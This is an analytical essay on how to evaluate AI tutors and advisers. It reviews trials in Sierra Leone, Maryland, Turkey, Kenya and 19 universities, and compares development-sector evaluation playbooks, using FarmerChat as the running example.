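Google's figures imply that pupils typically gain between 0.15 and 0.21 SD a year, since 0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7. The same effect equals more "years" of learning when pupils normally learn less in a year. If they learned only 0.05 SD a year, 0.258 SD would equal about five years.

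The number of months depends heavily on the rate used to convert standard deviations (SD) into learning time. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the research organisation Accelerate equated a difference of 0.11 SD with about three months of learning in an Arizona study of a maths website called Goblins. The study compared pupils who used the site more with pupils who used it less, so it does not show that Goblins caused the difference. At the Arizona rate, the Sierra Leone effect would equal about seven months of learning, and the Arizona difference would equal between six and nine months at Google's rate.

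The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years also leaves out the trial's uncertainty. Converting the full confidence interval gives a range from about seven weeks to more than three years. Pupils also studied the same topics as the other classes, not the next year's syllabus. Those other classes made almost no measurable progress during the trial, with an average gain of 0.007 SD. The result is clearer, though less exciting, when described as a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

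### A university assistant that few students used

The University of Maryland planned to offer an AI study assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a trial first. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the results of that trial, held in the autumn term of 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and answered questions using the readings, slides and video transcripts that instructors selected. The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the assistant. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

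*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports that students with access to an AI tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without access in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10% level. The abstract gives only the larger figure. Participation in the course website's discussions, quizzes and assignments fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

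These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole effect came from the students who opened it, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to below the first percentile, which is implausible after a few questions to a chatbot.

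The assistant's presence might have affected students who never opened it. According to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, grades also fell among non-users, perhaps because an official assistant made AI in general seem more acceptable. Students could then have relied more on other chatbots, which were available to both groups. This explanation is possible, but the trial did not randomise students' beliefs about what was allowed.

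Differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. Suppose instructors' average grades ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the same scale. The averages of two randomly chosen groups of 15 would then differ by up to 0.4 × √(2 ÷ 15) × 1.96 ≈ 0.29 SD in 95% of random draws, even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing sections of the same course reduces these differences but leaves fewer instructors to compare. Course grades also depend partly on how each instructor marks, and online participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions the instructor sets, so a common exam would have been a better test of learning.

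The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant harmed learning, though it gives no reason to expect a benefit. Students' use of it was not promising either. They asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors were using it by the end of term.

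Rice told Inside Higher Ed that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university is still holding back the wider launch, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. Rice also co-wrote the study, so an organisation with a stake in its own tool published an unfavourable result about it.

### Better practice and worse exams in Turkey

A school experiment in Turkey gives much stronger evidence that a chatbot can harm learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils as they practised maths (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). One group used GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third used textbooks and other traditional materials. An earlier version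 of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, says the experiment covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in three grades.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with pupils without AI | Later exam without AI, compared with the same pupils |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No detectable difference |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI solved 4 of 10 practice problems, those with GPT Base would solve about 6 and those with GPT Tutor about 9. If pupils without AI then scored 50 in the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base would score about 41.

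Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it without learning how to find them. The redesigned tutor largely prevented the harm but did not produce a benefit. A company that used practice scores to measure learning would have reported great success for both versions. It would also have ranked GPT Base above the textbook, although pupils who used GPT Base scored lower on the exam than those who used the textbook.

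### What remains when access ends

Whether an AI tutor's benefits are sustainable, in the DAC's sense, depends on how likely people are to keep using the tutor and how well they will perform without it. Most exams forbid chatbots, so even pupils who keep using a tutor will sometimes have to work without it.

The Turkish results can illustrate how the two combine. Suppose a person who has relied on GPT Base does 48% better than others on problems when it is available, and 17% worse when it is not. If it is available for a share p of future problems, the average effect is

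48p − 17(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than 17 ÷ 65, or about 26%. On this arithmetic, an office worker with constant access would come out well ahead, while a pupil who faces exams without it would lose. The threshold itself should not be taken literally, because the two percentages come from different tests and the loss may fade with time. The calculation also ignores the value of knowing enough maths to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

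A fuller test of sustainability would measure people while they have the tool, soon after they lose it, and again some months later. The last measurement would show whether a pupil who had fallen behind catches up, and whether the gain in Sierra Leone lasts. Google accepts that its short trial cannot replace longer studies of lasting effects. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, researchers followed doctors after taking the AI away, which shows that such a design is feasible.

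### Tools that instructors designed for their own classes

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which found gains on exams taken without AI. The researchers, including Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish study, gave instructors technical help to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, statistics and business analysis, over three terms. A lottery decided which classes would introduce their tools at once and which would wait a term.

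Instructors built coaching agents, practice tutors and simulations in which students questioned an AI playing a manager or customer. Most of these tools required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with exam scores from earlier years as the baseline. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) with students weighted equally and by 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) with classes weighted equally.

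Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier, negative trials to instructors' freedom to design and refine their tools. This is plausible, but the trial did not assign any class a standard tool for comparison. The Maryland instructors also had some control, since they chose the materials and could switch on the tutoring mode. Instructors who know the exam may also build a tool that prepares students for its particular questions. The researchers excluded classes whose assessments had changed meaningfully, so easier exams are an unlikely explanation, but the tools may still have prepared students more closely for the same kind of exam.

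The trial also shows why users' opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. Among surveyed students who had the tools, 16 times as many thought the tools had improved the course as thought the tools had made it worse. Yet students' official ratings of their courses and instructors were no higher in these classes than in the classes that waited for the tools, and the estimated effect was slightly negative.

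### A business adviser that helped stronger firms

No exam tests how well someone runs a business, so Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured revenue and profit in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food shops, through Facebook advertisements. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI adviser built on GPT-4 and available through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. One owner asked about changing a restaurant's menu, and another asked how a milk seller could expand. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

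The comparison group received a business guide published by the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that owners rarely read such guides and that offering them has no effect. Otis and colleagues provided one anyway because the results came from surveys, and owners who receive help may report better profits to please the researchers. If both groups felt the same pressure, the resulting bias would cancel out when the groups were compared.

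| Owners | Effect on revenue and profit in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below the median before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The average is close to zero because the effects in the two halves offset each other: (−0.09 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = 0.05. In percentage terms, weaker firms did nearly 10% worse with the adviser and stronger ones about 15% better. Readers given only the average would have concluded that the adviser neither helped nor harmed, when it may have reduced the income of the poorer half of the owners by a tenth.

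Averages in money can be even more misleading. If one owner earns $40 a month and another earns $200, a 10% loss for the first and a 15% gain for the second change their incomes by −$4 and +$30. Their combined income rises by 11%, but the poorer owner is worse off. An aid agency that exists to help the poor might reject a programme with these results.

Otis and colleagues registered the split by performance in advance, so it is unlikely to have come from searching through subgroups. They also planned splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no difference in either. The probability of a gap this large by chance was 0.013, or about 0.04 after a simple correction for three tests. The loss among weaker firms is clearer than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

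Unequal effects are hard to detect, which is one reason evaluators miss them. If the average effect in a trial has a standard error of s, the effect in each half of the sample has a standard error of √2 × s, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2s. Researchers therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as small as the average effect the trial was designed to find. In the Kenyan trial, the standard error was about 0.06 for the average effect and about 0.11, nearly twice as large, for the difference.

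In 2024 Otis and colleagues suggested that the split arose because weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead points to which advice owners chose to follow, and finds that neither the questions nor the advice seems to account for the split. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) adds that weaker owners lacked the judgment to reject generic or misleading suggestions. This fits the theory of change for an adviser, in which an owner has to pick a suggestion and carry it out. But the explanation is less secure than the split itself, because access to the adviser was assigned by lottery and owners' judgment was not.

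FutureEd's *From the Field* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment on AI for teachers, where the harm was greatest among pupils whose teachers were already weaker. But *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that in an experiment with 334 German university students, the benefits of an AI tutor were concentrated among those who knew less at the start. An evaluator therefore cannot predict from one trial who will lose in another, and has to plan a sample large enough to find out.

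### Why the results have opposite signs

| Trial and participants | What they got | Alternative | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: pupils aged 13 or older in Sierra Leone | Hints, in pairs, in teacher-led lessons | Ordinary lessons for the same hours | Outside company's test | +0.26 SD |
| Liu and colleagues: American undergraduates | An optional assistant, mostly set to answer directly | The same or similar courses without it | Final course grades | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
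| Bastani and colleagues: Turkish high-school pupils | GPT Base, during practice | Textbooks | Exam without AI | −17% |
| Bastani and colleagues: Turkish high-school pupils | GPT Tutor, during practice | Textbooks | Exam without AI | No detectable difference |
| Li and colleagues: students at 19 universities | Tools designed by their own instructors | Classes that waited a term | Supervised exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
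| Otis and colleagues: Kenyan business owners | Advice on WhatsApp | A business guide | Reported revenue and profit | −0.09 SD for weaker firms, +0.19 SD for stronger ones |

The tutor's design is the best-supported explanation, because the Turkish experiment compared two designs in the same setting. Both ran on GPT-4, so model quality cannot explain their different results. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its input from teachers, and the experiment does not show which mattered more. Hints alone also cannot explain the gain in Sierra Leone, since GPT Tutor gave hints and produced no gain.

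Restricting an AI tutor can also lower students' scores. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 students preparing for an economics exam. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read the textbook for ten minutes. This is consistent with the Turkish result, because the restriction applied to when students could ask for help, not to what the tutor would tell them. The term "guardrails" is therefore too vague to describe what makes a tutor effective.

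Teachers' involvement could explain more. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone, designed the tools in the 19 universities and supervised the successful sessions in Benin City. In Maryland, students largely chose for themselves whether to use the assistant. But teacher-led programmes also tended to have hints, planned activities and high use, so these trials cannot isolate the teacher's effect. Supervision alone is also not enough, since Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils in supervised sessions in Tennessee seldom asked their AI tutor for help.

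The alternative also matters, because an AI tutor that looks excellent compared with no help could look unremarkable compared with a good human tutor. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the classes without Gemini learned very little during the trial, so there was more room for improvement than in an American university. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring, using questions from the GRE, an entrance test for American postgraduate courses. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, but it defined "equivalent" as a difference of less than 0.25 SD, a margin almost as large as the entire effect in Sierra Leone.

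Some of the disagreement may come from measurement and chance. Maryland's course grades are the least comparable outcome, and the confidence intervals for Sierra Leone and the 19 universities both start close to zero. The Turkish loss is harder to explain this way, because it appeared with only one of the two versions of the tutor.

Researchers could separate the two leading explanations by randomising both the type of tutor and how classes use it, within the same schools. Some classes would use a tutor that gives hints and others one that gives answers. Half of each group would use it in teacher-led lessons and half for independent practice. Another group would have ordinary lessons, and all pupils would take the same exam without AI. The main comparisons would need about as many classes as the 48 in Sierra Leone. Testing whether hints work better when a teacher leads the lesson would take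 four times as many, or about 190.

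## FarmerChat and the playbooks for evaluating AI in development

Researchers tested the Sierra Leone tutor, the Maryland assistant and the Kenyan business adviser at different stages of development and measured different things. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) offers common guidance on what to test and when. The Center for Global Development published it in April 2026 with the Agency Fund, which supports non-profits that build AI products, and IDinsight, which evaluates social programmes. The three organisations have used FarmerChat, an app that advises farmers, to show how the guidance works in practice.

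The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* reports that technologists used "evaluation" to mean tests of a model's performance and safety, while economists used it to mean studies of literacy, crop yields or income. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes how the first version of the playbook came out of work with eight non-profits. Thirty experts then debated a draft in December 2025. The contributors include Robert Korom of Penda Health and Gabriel Demombynes, one of the two economists who checked the Millennium Villages' figures.

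### The four levels

| Level | Question | Method | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Experts write ideal answers to realistic questions; developers score the system against them and try to make it fail | Two or three standards with pass marks, at least one of them for safety; 30 to 50 test questions; expert review of the answers |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Track where users drop out, then test improvements | Automatic records of how many people use it once and how many return; conversations with users; an A/B test |
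| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Combine chat records with surveys and interviews | One outcome from the theory of change and one early warning of harm; a record of behaviour and a short survey; a small check outside the app |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve development outcomes? | Compare users with a counterfactual, for example in a randomised trial | A large enough sample, including for important subgroups; one frozen version or only a few; cost data |

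An A/B test gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. It shows which version does better, but not whether either is better than having no product.

Level 1 covers the whole system, because a good model can still fail if the rest of the system is bad. The Agency Fund (2025) gives the example of an AI adviser in Senegal that translates a farmer's question from Pulaar into English, finds relevant material, writes an answer and translates it back. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, the farmer would get a sound answer about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

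Average scores can hide a dangerous answer. Abrol, Chia and colleagues score a pregnancy helpline's replies out of 5 for relevance, empathy and completeness in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, the 2025 forerunner of the playbook. One harmless but unhelpful reply, to a woman whose mother-in-law is angry with her, gets 4, 3 and 3, or 67%. On the same scale, a kind and relevant reply that failed to send a woman with a danger sign to hospital could get 5, 5 and 1, or 73%. The minimum evaluation guards against this with a separate safety standard.

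But 50 test questions are too few to establish safety. By the 3 ÷ n rule for rare harms, a system that gives no harmful answers to 50 randomly chosen questions could still answer up to 6% of users' questions harmfully. The minimum is enough to catch a system that often goes wrong, but a product with millions of users needs a much larger test.

### What Digital Green has measured

Farmers can ask FarmerChat about crops, livestock, fertiliser or pests by voice, text or photograph. Digital Green, a non-profit, built it to reach farmers who rarely see an extension agent, an adviser who visits farms in person. The paper *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes extension services as slow and hard to expand, especially in remote areas. The app has served around 1.6 million farmers in six countries and logged 16 million interactions, about ten per farmer. These figures, and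 most of those below, come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote.

At Level 1, Digital Green gave its model extra training on farm advice. In one benchmark, this raised average recall, the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. The gain was much larger for some crops than for others, and the model may still be missing almost half of the correct responses. Recall also does not count false statements, so a model could score well and still recommend the wrong dose of a pesticide.

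*AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that the system's developers could use Farmer.Chat only by uploading their own material or joining a registered team, which restricted independent testing of its answers.

At Level 2, Digital Green shortened a long registration form, and completed sign-ups rose by 21%. When a phone company waived data charges for the app, queries rose by 31%. The rise in queries is only an association, and farmers may also ask more questions at planting time. Users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were interested or confused.

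The main evidence at Level 3 is a survey in Kenya in which around seven in ten users said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the app's advice. This is apparently the survey of 450 users in 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is what these farmers would have done without the advice, since a farmer with sick maize will usually do something about it. People who found the app useless may also have stopped using it before the survey.

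Women make up 35% of users and cost more to recruit than men. Interviews with women farmers gave little reason to think that advertising alone would help. The women were cautious because they had little trust in a male-dominated sector, and changes that made the app look credible and relevant to women helped more than extra spending. Kenyan women who used the app were especially likely to recommend it, but these answers come only from women who had already chosen to use it.

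FarmerChat has test scores and usage data at levels 1 and 2 and farmers' own accounts at level 3, but no results yet at level 4. The registry entry *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025) describes a trial in Kenya that began in September 2025 and is due to end in March 2027. It will measure farmers' knowledge, use of new techniques, productivity and income. The researchers, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and the universities of Chicago and Bordeaux, planned to randomly assign 600 villages in Nakuru County and follow them for two growing seasons.

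### A product that keeps changing

The Kenyan trial lasts 19 months, long enough for Digital Green to update the app many times. The usual analysis of a trial assumes that everyone in the treated group gets the same treatment, and updates can break that assumption. Google faced the same problem when it switched models during the Sierra Leone trial. Freezing the app would satisfy the assumption, but farmers in the trial would miss the improvements, and the result would describe a product that Digital Green may no longer offer.

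The playbook's alternative is to tag versions, so that researchers know which one each farmer used and when. Tags alone do not show which version works better, because farmers using the March version may have been planting and those using the August version harvesting. The Agency Fund therefore recommends assigning people to new versions at random and keeping a hold-out group on the original one. Researchers should also state in advance, in general terms, how their analysis will handle updates.

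A group that keeps the original version of the app can show what the updates added, but measuring the app's total impact requires a group without it. Suppose farmers without the app harvest 1,000 kg of maize per acre, those with the original version 1,040 kg and those with the latest version 1,060 kg. The updates have added 20 kg, and the latest version's total impact is 60 kg. Two years later, farmers without the app have started using ordinary chatbots and harvest 1,030 kg, while the other two figures have not changed. The updates still add 20 kg, but the latest version's total impact has halved to 30 kg, which a comparison of the two versions alone would not show.

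Keeping thousands of farmers without the app for years is expensive and may be unfair. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes measuring impact once against a group with no access, then testing each update against the version before it. Adding the gains from the updates to the original estimate gives a rough estimate of current impact. IDinsight acknowledges that this assumes the gains add up, and that the assumption weakens over time.

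Chance also inflates the total. Suppose a team tests ten updates that make no difference, and each test has a standard error of 10 kg. About five will look better by luck, by an average of 8 kg each. If the team adopts those five and adds up their apparent gains, it will report 5 × 8 = 40 kg of progress, which would make an original impact of 40 kg look like 80 kg. Comparing the latest version directly with a hold-out group on the original version would show no improvement, within the margin of error.

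### Predicting harvests from chat records

An A/B test can take two weeks, but a maize harvest takes months. The playbook suggests that teams consider a surrogate index, which predicts a slow outcome from several quick ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed the method for programmes such as job training, whose effects on earnings may take years to appear. It has three steps:

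1. Find data on people whose early outcomes S, background X and final outcome Y are all known, and estimate how Y depends on the other two: h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
2. In the new experiment, measure S and X, and use h to predict each person's final outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average in the treated group.

In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data.

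The method assumes that the programme affects the final outcome only through the early outcomes, and that the link between early and final outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Athey and colleagues work out the bias that results when these assumptions fail. The assumptions are easier to believe in California, where early employment was used to predict later employment, than for an app where chat records would be used to predict a harvest.

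A product update can break the link between usage and benefit. Suppose that in the first trial of a farm adviser, each question a farmer asked was associated with 10 kg more maize per acre, because each question produced one useful piece of advice. The developers then shorten the answers and end each one with an invitation to ask more. Farmers now have to ask three questions to learn what they used to learn from one.

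| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per farmer in a season | 6 | 12 |
| Useful pieces of advice | 6 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| Gain predicted from the number of questions | 6 × 10 = 60 kg | 12 × 10 = 120 kg |
| Actual gain | 6 × 10 = 60 kg | 4 × 10 = 40 kg |

Based on the index, the update should double the benefit, but it actually cut it by a third. Perfect random assignment and a million users would not correct this error. The opposite error is just as easy to make, since an update that answered everything at once would look like a failure because users would ask fewer questions.

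Adding better early measures, such as whether farmers changed their planting or spraying, would make the index harder to game. After each major update, the team should also weigh the harvest of a small random sample of farmers and re-estimate the link between the early measures and the harvest. The playbook's minimum for Level 3 includes an outside check of this kind.

Companies may use the method to predict an outcome even further from people's welfare. *From Metrics to Meaning* applies it to changes in a deployed chatbot whose users rate fewer than 5% of responses, using automatic scores in place of the missing ratings. This could help a company choose between versions, but the "final" outcome is whether users liked the answer.

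### When to run a trial

The organisations behind these playbooks agree that some AI products need a randomised trial, but disagree on how soon. The Agency Fund warns that impact evaluations often cost millions of dollars. It advises a team to wait until the first three levels look strong, the product is about to expand, the staff have time for a trial and the team is confident the product works. Abrol and colleagues also ask funders not to demand impact evaluations too early.

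Waiting to run a trial can make sense because low take-up can hide a product's benefits, and funders may then give up on an idea that needed only a better sign-up page. But requiring teams to be confident in their product first is troubling. Confident teams are not always right, as One Laptop per Child showed, and a team that fears a bad result can always say that its product is not ready. FarmerChat had reached well over a million farmers before anyone had measured its effect on a harvest. A funder could prevent indefinite delay by agreeing with the team in advance that the product will not expand beyond a set number of users without a trial.

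Preparing early would make that trial cheaper. The Agency Fund recommends building hold-out groups and staged launches into a product from the start, even if nobody plans a full evaluation yet.

IDinsight puts the trial earlier, in a sequence it calls only slightly different from the four-level one. Once the product is reasonably stable, a trial measures its impact, and A/B tests and early indicators guide later updates. The team runs another trial when the users, the product or the alternatives have changed too much for the first result to hold. The earlier trial matters for surrogate indices because nobody can know which chat records predict a harvest until a study has measured both. A team that leaves its trial until last has no sound basis for the indicators it uses in the meantime.

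Randomised trials have a still larger role in J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026). J-PAL lists six ways AI might help, from finding the people who most need a programme to raising government revenue. It wants officials to use trials to confirm that a finished product works, and also to compare AI with non-AI alternatives, choose between designs and decide how to expand. J-PAL concedes that few studies have been completed so far.

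The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that comments on pupils' essays so that teachers can spend more time with individuals. Abrol and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the pilot, in which pupils who used Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests. The state then introduced it statewide, and six more Brazilian states now use it. Officials had the trial result before they decided to expand the programme, unlike the Kenyan government with its contract teachers.

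Each organisation's advice suits the work it does. J-PAL's researchers run trials, while the Agency Fund supports products that are still taking shape.

### What happens around the app

The pregnancy helpline's funnel shows a gap in the four levels. Level 1 covers whether the answers are accurate, Level 2 how many women send a message, and Level 3 whether they understand the reply and act on it. None of these covers whether the clinic can treat the women who arrive, although better clinics would have helped far more women than a perfect model.

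IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* proposes process evaluation to fill this gap. It is most useful in three situations. In the first, the user is not the person the product is meant to help, as when a midwife uses an app to identify high-risk pregnancies. In the second, the product may change the behaviour of people who never use it, such as a teacher who prepares less because pupils have an AI tutor. In the third, the product depends on other systems, such as patient records and referral hospitals.

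IDinsight cites oral rehydration therapy as a precedent. This cheap mixture of salt, sugar and water worked for children with diarrhoea, but clinicians preferred intravenous drips, mothers wanted something to stop the diarrhoea, and distribution was weak. It spread after health programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare it themselves. A trial of the original clinic-based programme might have found little effect and led donors to drop an effective treatment.

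IDinsight wants satisfactory delivery to be a condition for starting an impact evaluation. This would avoid spending money on evaluating poorly delivered programs, but it could also produce results that hold only where delivery is unusually good. If clinics usually lack staff, a ministry needs to know what the app achieves under those conditions. The playbook now includes process evaluation as an optional extra method that teams can use at any level.

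### Proposals from outside the aid world

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, borrows the most from programme evaluation. It supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's evaluation manual, and covers theories of change, baselines, comparison groups and effects on different groups of people. It advises evaluators to consider an experiment first, because officials can easily control who has access to a digital tool. Officials can also give everyone access and encourage a random half to use it.

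The guidance suggests outcome harvesting for effects that nobody predicted. In this method, evaluators collect evidence of any change and work backwards to its causes. The guidance also suggests a pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that the project has failed and explain why.

These methods have a long record elsewhere, but all four of the guidance's AI case studies are hypothetical. In one, an AI system flags possible fraud in grant applications, and a lottery decides which officials see the flags. The evaluators cannot observe directly whether a rejection was correct, so they infer it from appeals. This would miss honest applicants who are rejected but do not appeal, which is a serious weakness if the system wrongly flags people who are unlikely to appeal.

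Approaching the problem from AI testing, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, while programme evaluation is better suited to measuring its longer-term effects on people and society. They adopt the theory of change and propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks. But their counterfactual is what would happen without the evaluation, whereas an aid evaluator would ask what would happen without the AI.

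In 2025 there was no organisation or infrastructure for such tests. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, an attempt to build one at Virginia State University. Panels of volunteers will carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report where they got stuck, ignored the answer or gave up. Automated scripts will run the same tasks to show how far ordinary use falls short of ideal use. This could reveal problems that a benchmark misses. But the volunteers have agreed to do the tasks, so the results will not show how many people would use the systems at home. Nor will comparing people with scripts show whether the AI left anyone better off. FRAME was still developing its test environment in March 2026.

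*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes the Impact-AI method, which relies on interviews to examine projects that claim to use AI for good. The researchers developed it in Germany with Greenpeace and another campaign group. Auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's organisers and technical staff, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. They ask about the theory of change, who took part in the design, energy use, and what will happen when the funding ends. They can also interview users and other people affected.

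A randomised trial would not answer many of these questions, such as why a project chose AI. But the method's core interviews are with people who have a stake in the project, and it has no comparison group, so it can document a plausible claim of impact but not test it. Züger and colleagues had tried the method on one project at their own institute and planned further audits.

### FarmerChat and the DAC criteria

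The four levels and the six DAC criteria overlap most on effectiveness. The table shows how much of each criterion the four levels would cover in an evaluation of FarmerChat.

| Criterion | What is known about FarmerChat | What the four levels cover |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Many farmers lack timely advice, but they may need money or buyers more | Whether people use the app, but not whether advice is their main need |
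| Coherence | Farmers also hear from extension agents and other AI services | Almost nothing |
| Effectiveness | About seven in ten surveyed users report acting on advice; 35% of users are women | Most of it, including differences between groups |
| Efficiency | No published cost per farmer helped | Costs, and an alternative if evaluators choose one for comparison |
| Impact, in the DAC's sense | A trial is measuring productivity and income | Direct effects, but not wider ones on markets, soil or public services |
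| Sustainability | The app is free to farmers | Whether users return, but not who will pay or whether benefits last |

High use does not prove relevance. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a Kenyan farmer whose app identifies fall armyworm from a photograph of her maize, and points out that the diagnosis does not give her the money to treat it. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports that farmers valued a different digital service for helping them sell more rather than grow more. An evaluator who began with FarmerChat's accuracy might never ask whether farmers would prefer credit or a buyer to advice.

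Coherence matters because a farmer may get advice from several sources. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and recommends that developers share data and a common body of farming knowledge. Otherwise, two apps could each pass Level 1 against their own experts' answers but recommend different planting dates. Digital Green has also helped more than 104,000 government extension agents run video training. If officials decide FarmerChat can replace those agents' visits, farmers without phones could lose their only source of advice.

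The most useful comparison for judging efficiency may be with a simpler digital service. PxD has run digital messaging services for farmers for ten years, and its *Launching our Experiment Registry* lists 15 trials of whether such messages work at all. If a text message about when to plant produces most of the gain, a conversational service may not be worth the extra cost.

The playbook treats spillovers mainly as contamination that can spoil a trial, and recommends assigning whole villages to reduce it. Under the DAC's impact criterion, spillovers are part of the result. Larger harvests could lower local maize prices, and heavier pesticide use could pollute a stream that several villages share. The Kenyan researchers plan to offer the app to more people in some of the treated villages, which may show whether the benefits change as more neighbours use it. To detect an effect on prices, they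 would also have to vary the share of villages with the app across market areas, as Egger and colleagues did with cash.

Farmers' continued use of a free app is weak evidence of sustainability, since someone else pays for the model and, in at least one partnership, for the data. Farmers might also keep the benefits without the app if they have learned how to recognise a pest or when to apply fertiliser. The Kenyan trial covers two growing seasons, so researchers could test this by withdrawing the app from a random group of villages before the second season and comparing their harvests with those of villages that kept it.
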